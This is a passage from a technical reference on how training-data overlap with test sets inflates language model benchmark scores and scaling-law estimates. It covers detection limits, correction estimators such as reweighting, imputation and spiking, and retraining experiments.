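$$e = \frac{|\text{mean score of seen items} - \text{mean score of unseen items}|}{\text{standard deviation of unseen items}}$$

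For a set of *m* items, the smallest share of seen items that the test has an 80% chance of detecting, with 5% false alarms, is then roughly

$$\alpha_{\min} \approx \frac{2.49}{e\sqrt{m}}$$

The table applies this to 1,000 items and the Hubble results for MMLU. It assumes that scores follow bell curves of equal spread and that the average for unseen items is known precisely.

| Copies of each seen item | Smallest detectable share, loss | Smallest detectable share, Min-K%++ |
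|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 28% |
| 4 | 17% | 9% |
| 16 | 5% | 4% |

If Min-K%++ finds nothing in such a set, the model probably didn't train on 16 copies each of more than about 4% of the items, but it could still have trained on one copy each of a quarter of them. These figures are rough, because Shihab and colleagues found that sample sizes calculated from this formula were unreliable in all nine of their well-matched trials. Simulating the test on the known items worked better. For a closed model, the tester may have no items with known status, and then can't tell what a negative result rules out.

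Oren and colleagues similarly limit their conclusion, inferring from their negative results on public models only that most of the test sets are unlikely to have appeared more than 2 to 10 times in the models' training data.

When transfer is measured as effective data, even a very small drop in loss from prior exposure can matter, so ruling out heavy exposure isn't enough. Suppose loss varies between emails with a standard deviation of 0.5 (an invented but plausible figure). The Pile's two held-out splits contain about 2,000 Enron emails. Comparing their average loss with that of a much larger number of training emails would reliably detect only drops of about 0.028 or more. In the worked example with a clean loss 0.5 above the irreducible loss, a drop of 0.028 inflates effective data by about 43%. An experimenter could therefore find no significant difference and still overestimate effective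 data by that much. Subtracting each email's loss under a reference model would help, because it removes much of the variation between easy and hard emails.

Dividing the data as Wang and colleagues do provides many more emails. The Pile has roughly half a million distinct Enron emails. Even if deduplication removed four fifths of them, a deduplicated Pythia checkpoint from halfway through the first pass would have trained on about 50,000 of the rest and not yet reached the other 50,000. With the same standard deviation, comparing these groups would detect a drop of about 0.008, which inflates effective data by about 10%. If the experimenter found no difference, recalling individual emails probably adds little more than that at the checkpoint tested. This result would not rule out help from related Enron emails.

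## Estimating and correcting the inflation

An experimenter who suspects that a model has seen part of the target can try to estimate how it would have scored otherwise. In order of increasing effort, the options are to drop the flagged items, give them less weight, impute the scores the model would have had on them if it hadn't seen them, add a known amount of target text to the training data, or retrain without the overlap. The first three work on a finished model but depend on assumptions about the items it has seen. The last two test those assumptions by experiment but require control of training.

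### Dropping the flagged items

Suppose a test has 100 questions and the model has seen 30 of them. Those 30 happen to be hard, and the model would have answered only 30% of them correctly without having seen them.

| Questions | Number | Observed accuracy | Accuracy without exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New to the model | 70 | 60% | 60% |
| Seen in training | 30 | 90% | 30% |
| Whole test | 100 | 69% | 51% |

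The observed score is 69% and the true one is 51%. Dropping the 30 seen questions gives 60%, which removes only half of the inflation, even though the experimenter has identified every seen question correctly. The remaining questions are easier than the full test, so the score on them is too high for a different reason. This is selection bias, and its size is

$$\text{error after dropping} = s\,(a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{seen}})$$

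where *s* is the share of seen items and each *a* is the accuracy without exposure. Here that is 0.3 × (0.60 − 0.30), or 9 points. The estimated performance gain, which compares the full score with the score on clean items, has the same bias and would report 9 points of inflation when the real figure is 18.

Dropping the seen questions can also make the estimate less accurate. If the model would have answered 80% of them correctly without exposure, the true score is 66%. Dropping them still gives 60%, which is further off than the uncorrected 69%.

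The seen items are unlikely to be a random sample, because people copy and discuss some questions more than others, and short or common wording is more likely to match a corpus by accident. *WinoWhat* (2025) sorted WinoGrande sentences by the kind of common sense they require, and found that those in RedPajama, an open reconstruction of Llama 1's training data, are a skewed sample of the validation set. This skew in subject makes it likely that seen and unseen items also differ in difficulty, though it doesn't prove that they do.

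An experimenter can quickly check whether the flagged items are harder than the clean ones by testing a model that can't have seen either group. If that model does much worse on the flagged items, dropping them will leave the score too high. The experimenter can also weight the clean items so that each category has the same share as in the full test, but this doesn't help if the flagged items are harder than others in their own category.

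Selection bias matters more when transfer is measured as effective data rather than as loss. Suppose 70% of the test tokens are in new emails, with a loss of 2.0, and 30% are in seen emails, with a loss of 1.8 that would have been 2.4 without exposure. The observed loss is 1.94, and dropping the seen emails raises it to 2.00, but the loss on the full test set without exposure would have been 2.12. With the loss curve from the earlier worked example (an irreducible loss of 1.5 and an exponent of 0.16), the observed loss overstates effective data by a factor of 8.5, and dropping the seen emails only reduces that factor to 3.8.

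### Reweighting and imputing

In practice the experimenter rarely knows which items the model has seen, and has only a probability for each. In the study of spiking mentioned earlier, Wei and colleagues compare four ways to estimate the clean score. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the model answers item *i* correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Let $m_i$ be the estimated probability that the item was in the training data, and $c_i$ the estimated probability that the model would have answered it correctly without exposure. For a test of *n* items, the estimators are:

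$$\hat\mu_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i$$

$$\hat\mu_{\text{reweighted}} = \frac{\sum_i (1-m_i)\,y_i}{\sum_i (1-m_i)}$$

$$\hat\mu_{\text{imputed}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_i$$

$$\hat\mu_{\text{combined}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[m_i c_i + (1-m_i)\,y_i\right]$$

The naive estimator is the ordinary score. Reweighting gives an item less weight the more likely the model is to have seen it, and is the same as dropping when every $m_i$ is 0 or 1. Imputing uses only the predictions, not the model's actual answers. The combined estimator relies on the actual answer when the item is probably new and on the prediction when the model has probably seen it.

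In the example, suppose the detector gives seen questions an average probability of 0.65 and new ones 0.15, and the predictions of clean accuracy are right on average for both groups. Suppose also that within each group the probabilities are unrelated to which answers are correct.

| Method | Estimated score |
|---|---|
| Naive | 69% |
| Reweighting | 64.5% |
| Dropping, with every seen question known | 60% |
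| Combined | 57.3% |
| Imputing | 51% (the true score) |

Imputation is the most accurate method here only because its predictions are perfect. If it predicted 45% accuracy on the seen questions instead of 30%, its overall estimate would be 55.5%. The combined estimate is too high because the detector does not identify the seen questions with certainty, so each inflated answer on those questions still counts at 35% of its value.

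The same formulas work for loss if $y_i$ is the loss on a text and $c_i$ is the predicted clean loss. An experimenter could predict the clean loss from the loss of a second model that has not seen the text, after comparing the two models' losses on text that is new to both.

### Calibrating with spiked items

A raw detector score can't be used directly as the probability $m_i$. A low loss might mean a 20% chance of exposure or an 80% chance, and telling which requires items whose exposure status is known. Wei and colleagues propose that developers "spike" the training data with a random sample of test items, each inserted a known number of times, and then fit a curve that converts detector scores into probabilities. The paper uses Platt scaling, which has only two parameters.

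They tested this on the Hubble models with 8 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens. The standard model trained without the inserted test items, so its score is the clean score that an estimator should recover. They set aside half of the items, about 4,000, for calibration and repeatedly drew tests of 500 questions from the rest, with 30% of the questions contaminated. The contaminated items were a random sample in some trials and all easy, all of medium difficulty or all hard in others.

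To get $m_i$, they calibrated Min-K%++, one of the detectors described earlier. For $c_i$, they used another model's confidence in the correct answer (Qwen3 8B), assuming that questions hard for one model are usually hard for another. The table gives the typical error on MMLU in percentage points (the root mean square over 1,000 trials).

| Estimator | Random, 1 copy | Random, 16 copies | Random, 64 or 256 copies | Easy items, 64 or 256 copies | Medium items, 64 or 256 copies | Hard items, 64 or 256 copies |
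|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 | 0.5 | 10.3 | 29.2 |
| Reweighted | 1.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 4.1 | 22.3 |
| Imputed | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 15.5 | 6.1 | 10.5 |
| Combined | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 15.4 |

The combined estimator did best when contamination was heavy and random. When the model had seen easy questions, which it would mostly have answered correctly anyway, every correction made the score worse. When it had seen hard questions, reweighting left an error of 22 points because of selection bias, and imputation reduced that error to 10 points.

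With one copy per item, no estimator did noticeably better than leaving the score uncorrected. Most Enron emails have about two copies in the Pile, so such a correction would probably add as much noise as it removes. That is acceptable for accuracy, which one copy distorts only slightly, but not for effective data.

Reweighting removed only about half of the error even with 64 or 256 copies, where Min-K%++ ranked seen items above unseen ones almost perfectly. This is probably because the calibration items included some with a single copy, which look almost the same as unseen items. A curve fitted to all the calibration items rises slowly and gives even items that were clearly seen a probability of having been seen well below 1.

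The choice of second model also matters. Replacing Qwen3 with Llama 3.1 raised the combined estimator's error under heavy random contamination from 1.8 to 9.6 points. On PopQA, a test of factual questions, imputing with Qwen3 had an error of 1.4 points, compared with 9.1 for combining. A developer with a real model has no clean twin to check the estimators against, and would do well to report several.

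Calibrating the detector for reweighting took only about ten spiked items under heavy contamination, whereas predicting correctness took several hundred. A detector calibrated on one dataset often worked on another. With Min-K% calibrated only on Wikipedia passages, reweighting cut the error on heavily contaminated MMLU from 13.1 to 5.5 points, but with Min-K%++ calibrated the same way, the error stayed at 13.1.

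These results overstate how well the method works in some respects. The contamination consists entirely of exact copies. The simulation also takes the answers to unseen items from the clean model, so it omits random differences between training runs and any effect of the inserted items on the unseen ones.

The larger limitation is that spiking requires control of training. Nobody can spike Pythia now that it has been trained, and nobody outside the company that trains a commercial model can spike that model. For text from the Pile, an experimenter can instead calibrate on documents from before and after a Pythia checkpoint in the training order, as in the comparison described earlier. This doesn't work for a benchmark that isn't in the Pile.

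### Imputing from paraphrases

Someone with access only to a finished model can reword the test questions and use the score on the new wording as an estimate of the clean score. This works if recall depends on the original wording. As described earlier, it often did in the Hubble models, but a Llama 2 model gained a great deal from paraphrases.

In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) measured how much inflation this approach misses. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters for three passes over 1,000 examples, which included 100 GSM8K problems in their published wording. Another 100 problems served as a control. Averaged over four runs of each model, the leaked problems gained 25 points relative to the control in their original wording and 19 points in rewordings the models had never seen. Comparing the two wordings therefore reveals only 6 of the 25 points. They estimate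 that 76% of the inflation stays hidden, with an interval from 50% to 113%.

StableLM 2, one of the models, gained 18 points on the original wording and 21 on the rewordings, the opposite of the expected pattern. Results were even worse on ARC, a multiple-choice science test. After training on questions followed by the text of the correct answer, the same model gained 49 points on the original questions and 51 on reworded ones. The answer options had not been reworded, so the model only had to recognise the correct one.

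The text was concentrated at the very end of training, when recall is strongest. The hidden share may be smaller when a few copies are spread through pretraining, but no one has measured it in that case.

Rewording can also change how hard a question is. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) reanalysed answers from 47 public models and from Llama 2 models that another team had deliberately contaminated. On HellaSwag, even the clean base models scored about 21 points lower on paraphrased questions than on the originals. An experimenter who attributed that drop to recall would wrongly conclude that the clean models were heavily contaminated.

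Xiao and Cheng therefore subtract the gap of a clean base model. After this correction, the gap averaged 18.7 points for models fine-tuned on the test set and was −1.2 points for two models fine-tuned only on the official training examples. The method did not detect models that had trained on the paraphrases themselves, which had a gap of −9.1 points. Comparing the paraphrases with newly written questions detected those models, giving a gap of 33.4 points.

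They also found that ranking the 47 public models by paraphrased instead of original questions moved no model by more than three places. Since recall can survive rewording, the two rankings could share the same inflation. The newly written questions are better evidence, and they also gave a similar ranking (a correlation of 0.972). Shared inflation may therefore do little harm when an experiment is meant only to find which of several models transfers best. It can still distort that comparison if the models had different pretraining data with different amounts of overlap, and it distorts any measurement of how much transfer there is.

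An auditor without a clean base model can still report a range for the advantage due to exposure. Opoku and Banahene write new questions, keep them private, and measure how much rewording alone changes the score on them. Suppose the original wording scores between 1 and 9 points higher than the reworded version on the public test and between −2 and 4 points higher on the private questions, and the auditor allows the effect of rewording alone to differ by up to 2 points between the two tests. Subtracting the private difference from the public one, with that allowance, puts the advantage due to exposure between 1 − 4 − 2 = −5 and 9 + 2 + 2 = 13 points.

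Such ranges are wide. With 200 public and 60 private problems, a rule that required both the raw advantage and this range to exclude zero detected a simulated 10-point advantage on GSM8K in only 5% of audits. Even a narrow range covers only the advantage of the original wording, not the recall that carries over to the paraphrases.

### Adding a known dose of Python

Adding a known amount of target text to the pretraining corpus can also show how much transfer comes from overlap. Hernandez and colleagues did this because their English pretraining text probably contained some Python, for example in programming tutorials. Before any fine-tuning, their larger models predicted Python about as well as models trained from scratch on about 72 million characters of Python, equal to 0.3% of the 24-billion-character text corpus. This performance could have come from transfer from English, or the corpus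 could have contained that much Python.

They mixed a further 0.3% of Python into the corpus and measured again, without counting how much it already contained. They reasoned that if the corpus already contained 0.3%, this would double the amount of Python and so double the effective data. The effective data instead increased by a factor of 4.5, so they concluded that most of the original effect was transfer from text.

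The following analysis is this reference's own. The effective data rose from 0.3% of the corpus to 4.5 × 0.3% = 1.35%, a gain of 1.05 percentage points from 0.3 points of added Python. Each added character was therefore worth 3.5 characters of training from scratch. If stray Python was worth as much per character, then 0.086% of it explains the whole of the original effect, because 0.086% × 3.5 ≈ 0.3%. Other explanations fit equally well:

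| Explanation of the original effect | Stray Python in the corpus | Worth of each stray character | Effective data from English alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from English | None | – | 0.3% |
| Half from each | 0.043% | 3.5 | 0.15% |
| All from stray Python | 0.086% | 3.5 | None |
| All from stray Python of a less useful kind | 0.3% | 1 | None |

All four give 0.3% before the dose and 1.35% after it. The last row is possible because snippets in web pages may teach a model less about whole program files than the added Python does, particularly if the added Python came from the same GitHub collection as the test set.

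The experiment rules out the simplest worry, that 0.3% of the English text was stray Python and every Python character, stray or added, was worth exactly one. It also suggests that English makes Python more useful to the model, since an added character was worth 3.5 rather than 1. In the third row, that extra value accounts for about 70% of the original effect. It is reasonable to call this transfer, but it depends on the model seeing some Python. The control doesn't show that a model trained on English alone would have learned to predict Python at all.

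The amounts are large compared with the fine-tuning data. A share of 0.086% is about 21 million characters, roughly 70 times the 300,000 characters of Python in the earlier fine-tuning example.

More doses of the same kind might not settle the matter. If each added character is always worth 3.5, every dose gives a point on the same straight line, whichever row of the table is true. Small doses would help if each character is worth less as the amount grows. For example, suppose effective data from Python grows with the square root of the amount of Python. Stray Python could then account for the whole original effect if it made up 0.016% of the corpus. A dose of 0.01% would multiply effective data by 1.28 in that case, but by 1.64 if the original effect came entirely from English. At 0.3% both predictions are 4.5, so the dose Hernandez and colleagues chose can't distinguish between them.

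The decisive test would be to remove 90% of the stray Python and retrain. This would cut the original effect by about 90% if stray Python explains it and the worth per character is constant, but would leave it almost unchanged if English explains it. Counting the Python first would take less work and might settle the question. If a careful search found that only 0.01% of the pretraining text was Python, at a worth of 3.5 per character it would explain about an eighth of the effect.

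The timing of the dose also matters. *Just Go Parallel* (2025) put all of its translated sentence pairs at the beginning of training, and the model completely lost its ability to translate once they ran out. An experimenter who wants to imitate stray text has to spread the dose through the whole run.

### Removing the overlap and retraining

Foreign text in "English" corpora raises the same problem as stray Python. Researchers had reported that models trained only on English transfer surprisingly well to other languages. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) found that up to about 1% of the text in these models' corpora was not English, which came to hundreds of millions of tokens in the largest. RoBERTa, one of the models they tested, performed better in languages that made up more of its training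 data. Blevins and Zettlemoyer said the obvious next step was to retrain on purely English text, but they doubted that anyone could clean a web corpus well enough.

In a related experiment, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026, *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*) trained models with 1.35 billion parameters on English and one other language, with and without the 2% of documents that mix the two. They measured translation with BLEU, which scores the overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. Removing the mixed documents cut the average score from 22.3 to 9.8. Putting back only those that contain a text and its translation raised it to 20.2, while putting back only those that merely switch between languages raised it to 12.4. Removing the mixed documents also lowered reading comprehension across languages by about 10%, but scores on reasoning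 tests hardly changed.

Documents with translations make up about 14% of the 2%, or roughly 0.3% of the corpus. A share as small as the one in the Python experiment can therefore produce most of an ability that looks like transfer between separate languages. Removal also affected one task severely and others barely, so a result for one target is weak evidence about another.

The model had gained the lost points by learning to translate from examples of translation, not by recalling test sentences. This is legitimate if the aim is a good translator, but it is a confound if the claim is that separate English and French texts are enough to learn translation. Removing text and retraining measures everything the model gained from that text, without separating recalled passages from more general learning.

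In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) found that models score higher on a set of tests after training on documents whose word frequencies resemble those of the tests. For a model with 1.34 billion parameters, average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests was 58.26% with randomly chosen documents and 62.39% with documents chosen this way. The chosen documents might simply have contained more test items, so the researchers then removed text, but only text with copied wording.

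To find out, they searched all 630 million documents of their web corpus, DCLM, for any run of 13 words that also occurs in one of 12 tests. They removed every document with a match, about 800,000 in all (0.13% of the corpus). They then repeated the selection and trained new models from scratch on 70 billion tokens.

| Training documents | Accuracy before removal | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
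| Chosen for similar word frequencies | 62.39% | 62.17% |
| Chosen at random | 58.26% | 58.77% |
| Difference | 4.13 points | 3.40 points |

Kim and colleagues conclude that contamination doesn't explain the gain. Most of the gain survived the removal, but they did only one run of each kind, so their estimate of the loss is imprecise. Judging by the variation between their earlier runs, the change of 0.73 points has a standard error of about 0.9. The results are consistent with no change, and also with a true loss of more than half the gain. The model trained on random documents improved after the removal, probably because of noise.

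Another check in the same study took less compute and was more precise. Kim and colleagues rescored the original models after removing the 161 test items, out of 36,934, that shared a 13-word run with the corpus, and the gain went from 4.13 to 4.16 points. They removed so few items that selection bias can hardly matter. Neither check covers paraphrases, and there was little copied text to begin with. In samples of up to a million documents from each of four corpora, nine of the 12 tests had matches for under 0.3% of their items, though samples that small would miss most items with only a few copies.

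The cleanest control for the Enron experiment is to retrain the same Pythia model without the emails. Shao and colleagues needed about 6,144 A100 GPU-hours to train each of their 12 models. At the same rate of computation, a Pythia run of this size would take about 27,000 GPU-hours. One retrained model would not be enough, because the Enron emails are the Pile's only dedicated collection of email, and a model trained without them would also know less about email in general. A second run with other companies' emails in their place would separate the two effects. The difference between that model's gain and the original's is the part that depends on having seen Enron's own emails.

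## What overlap does to scaling-law studies

A scaling study tests many models on the same text. If that text overlaps with the pretraining data, larger models recall more of it, so overlap lowers their loss more. This distorts both the slope and the level of the fitted curve. If recall lowered every model's loss by the same amount, the curve would be too low but would have the right slope.

### Why the error doesn't cancel

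Suppose 10% of the tokens in a test overlap with the pretraining data. A small model barely recalls these tokens, while a large model recalls them well.

| | Small model | Large model | Gain from scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean loss | 2.40 | 2.20 | 0.20 |
| Loss on the overlapping 10% | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Observed loss on the whole test | 2.36 | 2.03 | 0.33 |

The observed gain is 65% larger than the true one. The large model is still ahead, as it should be, so checking the ranking would not reveal the error. If *q* is the share of overlapping tokens, the error in the gain is

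$$\Delta_{obs} - \Delta_c = q\,(\Delta_r - \Delta_c)$$

where each Δ is the fall in loss from the small model to the large one: observed on the whole test, clean, and on the overlapping tokens. The error is zero only if the loss on the overlapping tokens falls by as much as the clean loss. In this example, each 1% of overlap adds 6.5% to the apparent gain.

Extrapolation increases the error. If the large model has ten times as many parameters and loss follows a simple power law, the clean losses give an exponent of 0.038 and the observed losses give 0.065. Extending the curves to a model ten times larger again gives a loss of 2.02 from the clean curve and 1.75 from the contaminated one. But even perfect recall of the overlapping tokens could lower the loss on this test only to 0.9 × 2.02 = 1.82. The contaminated curve therefore has to flatten, and a researcher could mistake this for a limit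 on the gains from scaling.

Converting loss to effective data magnifies the error further. If both models follow the loss curve from the earlier examples, with an irreducible loss of 1.5 and an exponent of 0.16, recall inflates effective data by a factor of 1.3 for the small model and 5.7 for the large one. This adds about 0.63 to the exponent on model size, more than the 0.38 that Hernandez and colleagues measured for transfer from text to Python.

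### An experiment with known numbers of copies

Schaeffer and colleagues measured what overlap does to a fitted scaling law. They trained models with 34, 62, 93, 153 and 344 million parameters on educational web pages mixed with copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 problems with worked solutions. The number of copies ranged from 0 to 3,162. Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and the copies replaced web text, so contamination didn't lengthen training. For each number of copies *R*, they fitted

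$$L(C,R) = E(R) + C_0(R)\,C^{-\alpha(R)}$$

where *C* is the computing used in training.

The irreducible loss *E* fell from 3.594 with no copies to 0.0347 with 316. The exponent α rose, so the contaminated losses also approached their lower limit faster. The equation still fitted these losses well, with an average error below 0.01 at every number of copies, so the quality of the fit did not reveal the contamination.

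With a single copy of the test set in the training data, almost all the models had a loss below 3.594, the limit that the fit predicts for clean training with unlimited compute. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that, under the usual assumptions about scaling laws, contamination can reduce loss more than infinite compute would.

This conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of 3.594, which is extrapolated from a fit of three constants to five small models, each trained once. At a loss of 3.594, a model gives the correct token a geometric-mean probability of about 2.7%, which seems a very poor limit for mathematical text. Barnett's fit for recent mathematics papers predicted a loss of 1.87 for a 2.8-billion-parameter model, although the text and tokeniser were different. A larger clean model would probably also reach a loss below 3.594. The result is better evidence that small-scale fits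 give unreliable values of *E* than that one copy is worth infinite compute.

The amount of contamination relative to the corpus also changed with model size. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, which gives these shares of the training text:

| Parameters | Training tokens | One copy | 316 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million | 0.68 billion | 0.2% | 65% |
| 93 million | 1.9 billion | 0.08% | 24% |
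| 344 million | 6.9 billion | 0.02% | 6% |

The smallest corpus could not hold a thousand copies, and only the largest could hold 3,162. Within each fitted curve, the copies therefore made up a tenth as large a share of the largest model's corpus as of the smallest model's. Larger models still benefited more from any given number of copies, which is direct evidence that overlap biases the slope.

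One copy of the test set may lower a model's loss partly by teaching it the notation and usual steps of MATH solutions, rather than only through recall of individual problems. Educational web pages probably contain few worked competition solutions in MATH's format, and one copy of the test set adds 5,000 of them. Inserting only half of the test set and measuring the loss on both halves would separate this kind of learning from recall.

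Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed their numbers to check whether the models had learned mathematics. Accuracy on both versions stayed between 0% and 0.04%, whatever the number of copies, so the gains in accuracy on the original problems came from recall. Some of the drop in loss may have had another cause, because a model can get better at predicting solutions long before it can solve a problem.

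Contamination also took many more copies to show up in accuracy than in loss. Accuracy stayed near the clean baseline up to about 10 copies and jumped to near its maximum at around 100. A model has to produce a whole solution to get credit, so small errors add up. With an average loss of 0.01 per token, a model that samples from its own probabilities reproduces a given 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution 2% of the time. If a scaling study reports only accuracy, gradually improving recall could therefore look like a sudden new ability.

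The measured effect of contamination also depends on sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. At zero, the model always picks the most likely one. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved accuracy in models with up to 10 copies but cut it as much as 40-fold in heavily contaminated ones.

### When more training pushes the other way

More training on fresh text weakens recall, as described earlier, so a study that varies the amount of data can underestimate the benefit of scale. Suppose extra training lowers a model's loss on clean text from 2.4 to 2.2 but weakens its recall of the overlapping 10%, where loss rises from 0.5 to 1.5. The observed loss falls only from 2.21 to 2.13, so the apparent gain is 0.08 instead of 0.20.

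Schaeffer and colleagues trained models on up to 16 times the compute-optimal amount of text while keeping the number of copies of the test set fixed. The extra text lowered the test loss of clean models but raised that of contaminated ones, starting at 32 copies for the 34-million-parameter model and at one copy for the 93-million-parameter model. They conclude that larger models lose the advantage of contamination more easily. The larger model may instead have had a larger advantage to lose, because it had recalled more from the same copy.

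The direction of the bias therefore depends on how a study increases scale:

| What the study increases | What happens to recall | Likely error in the gain from scale |
|---|---|---|
| Model size, with the same training text | Rises | Too large |
| Model size and fresh text together, with a fixed number of copies | Larger models recall more, but the copies are more diluted | Uncertain; too large in the MATH experiment |
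| Fresh text only, with a fixed number of copies | Fades | Too small |
| Passes over the same text | Rises | Too large |

The Pythia models belong in the first row. They all trained on the same amount of text, so the largest are the most likely to recall it, as described earlier, and this should make the scaling curve too steep.

A study that varies model size and the amount of fresh text separately can both overestimate the value of extra parameters and underestimate the value of extra text. Within the range it measured, its recommended model sizes would then be too large for their training data.

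### What fine-tuning on a contaminated model shows about transfer

Schaeffer and colleagues found that fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems lowered the test loss of models pretrained with few copies of the test set and raised it for models pretrained with many. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fine-tuning in a transfer experiment lowers a clean model's test loss from 3.0 to 2.6 and raises a contaminated model's from 1.0 to 1.6. The contaminated model still has the lower loss, so an experimenter unaware of the contamination would overestimate what it gained from pretraining and also conclude that the fine-tuning data does harm.

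The case of 10 copies, where fine-tuning had no effect, may be the most misleading because nothing looks wrong. If fine-tuning doesn't change the loss, total effective data stays constant, and the exponent on fine-tuning data in Hernandez and colleagues' formula is near zero. That would normally suggest the pretraining text and the target are close, but here it would only mean that forgetting had cancelled out learning.

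An experimenter could also mistake a rise in loss for what Hernandez and colleagues call ossification. When Python data was plentiful, their small pretrained models ended up worse than models trained from scratch, as if pretraining had made the weights harder to change. The experimenter can distinguish the two by comparing the fine-tuned model's loss with its loss before fine-tuning and with that of a model trained from scratch. An ossified model does worse than the one trained from scratch, whereas a contaminated model does worse than it did before fine-tuning but may still be well ahead of the one trained from scratch.

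Testing on altered problems is more direct. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning lowered the loss on problems with changed numbers in 14 of 17 conditions, by as much as 2.8. The experiment used small models, a single benchmark, and the same format for pretraining and fine-tuning, so the turning point of 10 copies is unlikely to apply elsewhere.

### How two influential scaling studies handled overlap

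In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on WebText2, which consists of web pages linked from Reddit. They measured loss on held-out WebText2 pages and on four other collections: BookCorpus, other internet books, Common Crawl and English Wikipedia. Loss on the other collections fell with model size at nearly the same rate as on WebText2, but stayed higher by a roughly constant amount. They concluded that models incur a fixed penalty on a new kind of text but otherwise improve on it in step with their performance on the training distribution.

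"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" reports no check for overlap between WebText2, its training set, and the four other collections it uses to test transfer, and doesn't list overlap among its caveats. Some overlap is likely, because WebText2 consists of pages that Reddit users linked to, and Common Crawl, one of the four, also collects such pages. The standard training run processed about 131 billion tokens from a corpus of 23 billion, so a model trained on any shared page nearly six times.

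If recall had been strong, the difference in loss between WebText2 and the other collections should have shrunk as models grew. Kaplan and colleagues found that the difference grew very slowly instead. This suggests that recall had little effect on their conclusion, though it may have hidden a somewhat faster increase in the difference.

The Chinchilla study largely avoided the problem in its main fits. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. One of their three methods was to fit the equation

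$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. They used the training loss, smoothed over neighbouring steps, in place of the loss on a separate test set. They made less than one pass over the data, so each batch was new to the model when it predicted it, and the training loss was as good an estimate as a test loss.

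This works only if the corpus contains few duplicates. It would work badly in the plain Pile, because about a third of the text in one pass is a second or third copy that Gao and colleagues included deliberately. Late in training, a Pythia model has already trained on an earlier copy of much of the text it is predicting. A scaling law fitted to training loss would therefore include the effect of recall, which would be greater for larger models.

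Hoffmann and colleagues do warn that leaked test text may have inflated Chinchilla's results on text-prediction tests, because it trained on about four times as much data as Gopher, the earlier DeepMind model they compare it with. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Gopher has 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Both used about the same amount of computing. Chinchilla did better on every part of the Pile they tested. On WikiText-103, a test made from Wikipedia articles, it had a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 7.16, compared with Gopher's 7.75. Because of the possible leakage, they gave more weight to other tests, including MMLU and BIG-bench.

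The warning is reasonable, since a small difference in recall could explain the WikiText result. The two perplexities correspond to losses of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.05 for Gopher. If the models were otherwise equal, Chinchilla would need to recall only about 5% more of the test set than Gopher, with a loss of 0.5 on the recalled text, to explain the whole difference. The sampling rates in the paper imply that Chinchilla made about 3.4 passes over Wikipedia and Gopher about 1.5. But Gopher is four times larger and trained on much less other text, so it may have recalled more from each pass. Nobody can tell which model benefited more without searching the training data and measuring loss separately on matching and new passages.

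### Repeated training text

Repeated text causes a related problem even when the test set is clean. Scaling laws like Chinchilla's treat every training token as new, but a model learns less from a second pass over the same text than from fresh text, and memorises the repeated text more strongly. Schaeffer and colleagues cite an experiment in which repeating 0.1% of the tokens 100 times made a model noticeably worse on new text. Heavy repetition can therefore lower the loss on the repeated passages and raise it on other text.

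Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested whether the Chinchilla equation still works when models make many passes over a small corpus. They trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100 to 400 million unique tokens. If *U* is the number of unique tokens and takes the place of *D*, the equation predicts that the loss from having less data is

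$$L(N,U_1) - L(N,U_2) = B\,(U_1^{-\beta} - U_2^{-\beta})$$

The terms containing *N* cancel, so this difference should be the same for every model size. In the experiments it grew with model size, so a shortage of unique text harmed large models more. Xu and colleagues propose a law in which the effect of data depends on model size. This law fitted their results and another group's better than the Chinchilla equation.

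Recall of overlapping text depends on model size and the amount of data together, so an equation that adds a separate term for each can't represent it properly. Fitting such an equation to contaminated losses distorts *E* or the other constants. A better fit from a law that combines the two variables isn't evidence of overlap, because repeated training data produces the same improvement in fit on clean tests.

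The size of the penalty also depends on how researchers train the model. With 100 million unique tokens, Xu and colleagues lowered the loss of a 257-million-parameter model from 3.88 to 3.42 by using much stronger weight decay and retuning the learning rate and number of passes. Scaling studies that repeat data should therefore tune these settings for each model size. Otherwise, researchers may mistake differences in overfitting for effects of scale.

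### Training on the test task

Some models do better on a test because they were trained on that kind of task, even if they never saw the test items. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this training on the test task. Developers do it when they add question-and-answer examples to pretraining data, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard it as acceptable or at least unavoidable, but it distorts comparisons between models that have had different amounts of such training.

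"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compares 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Given the same pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data for each test, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards, the difference between newer and older models on each test was half a point and not statistically significant.

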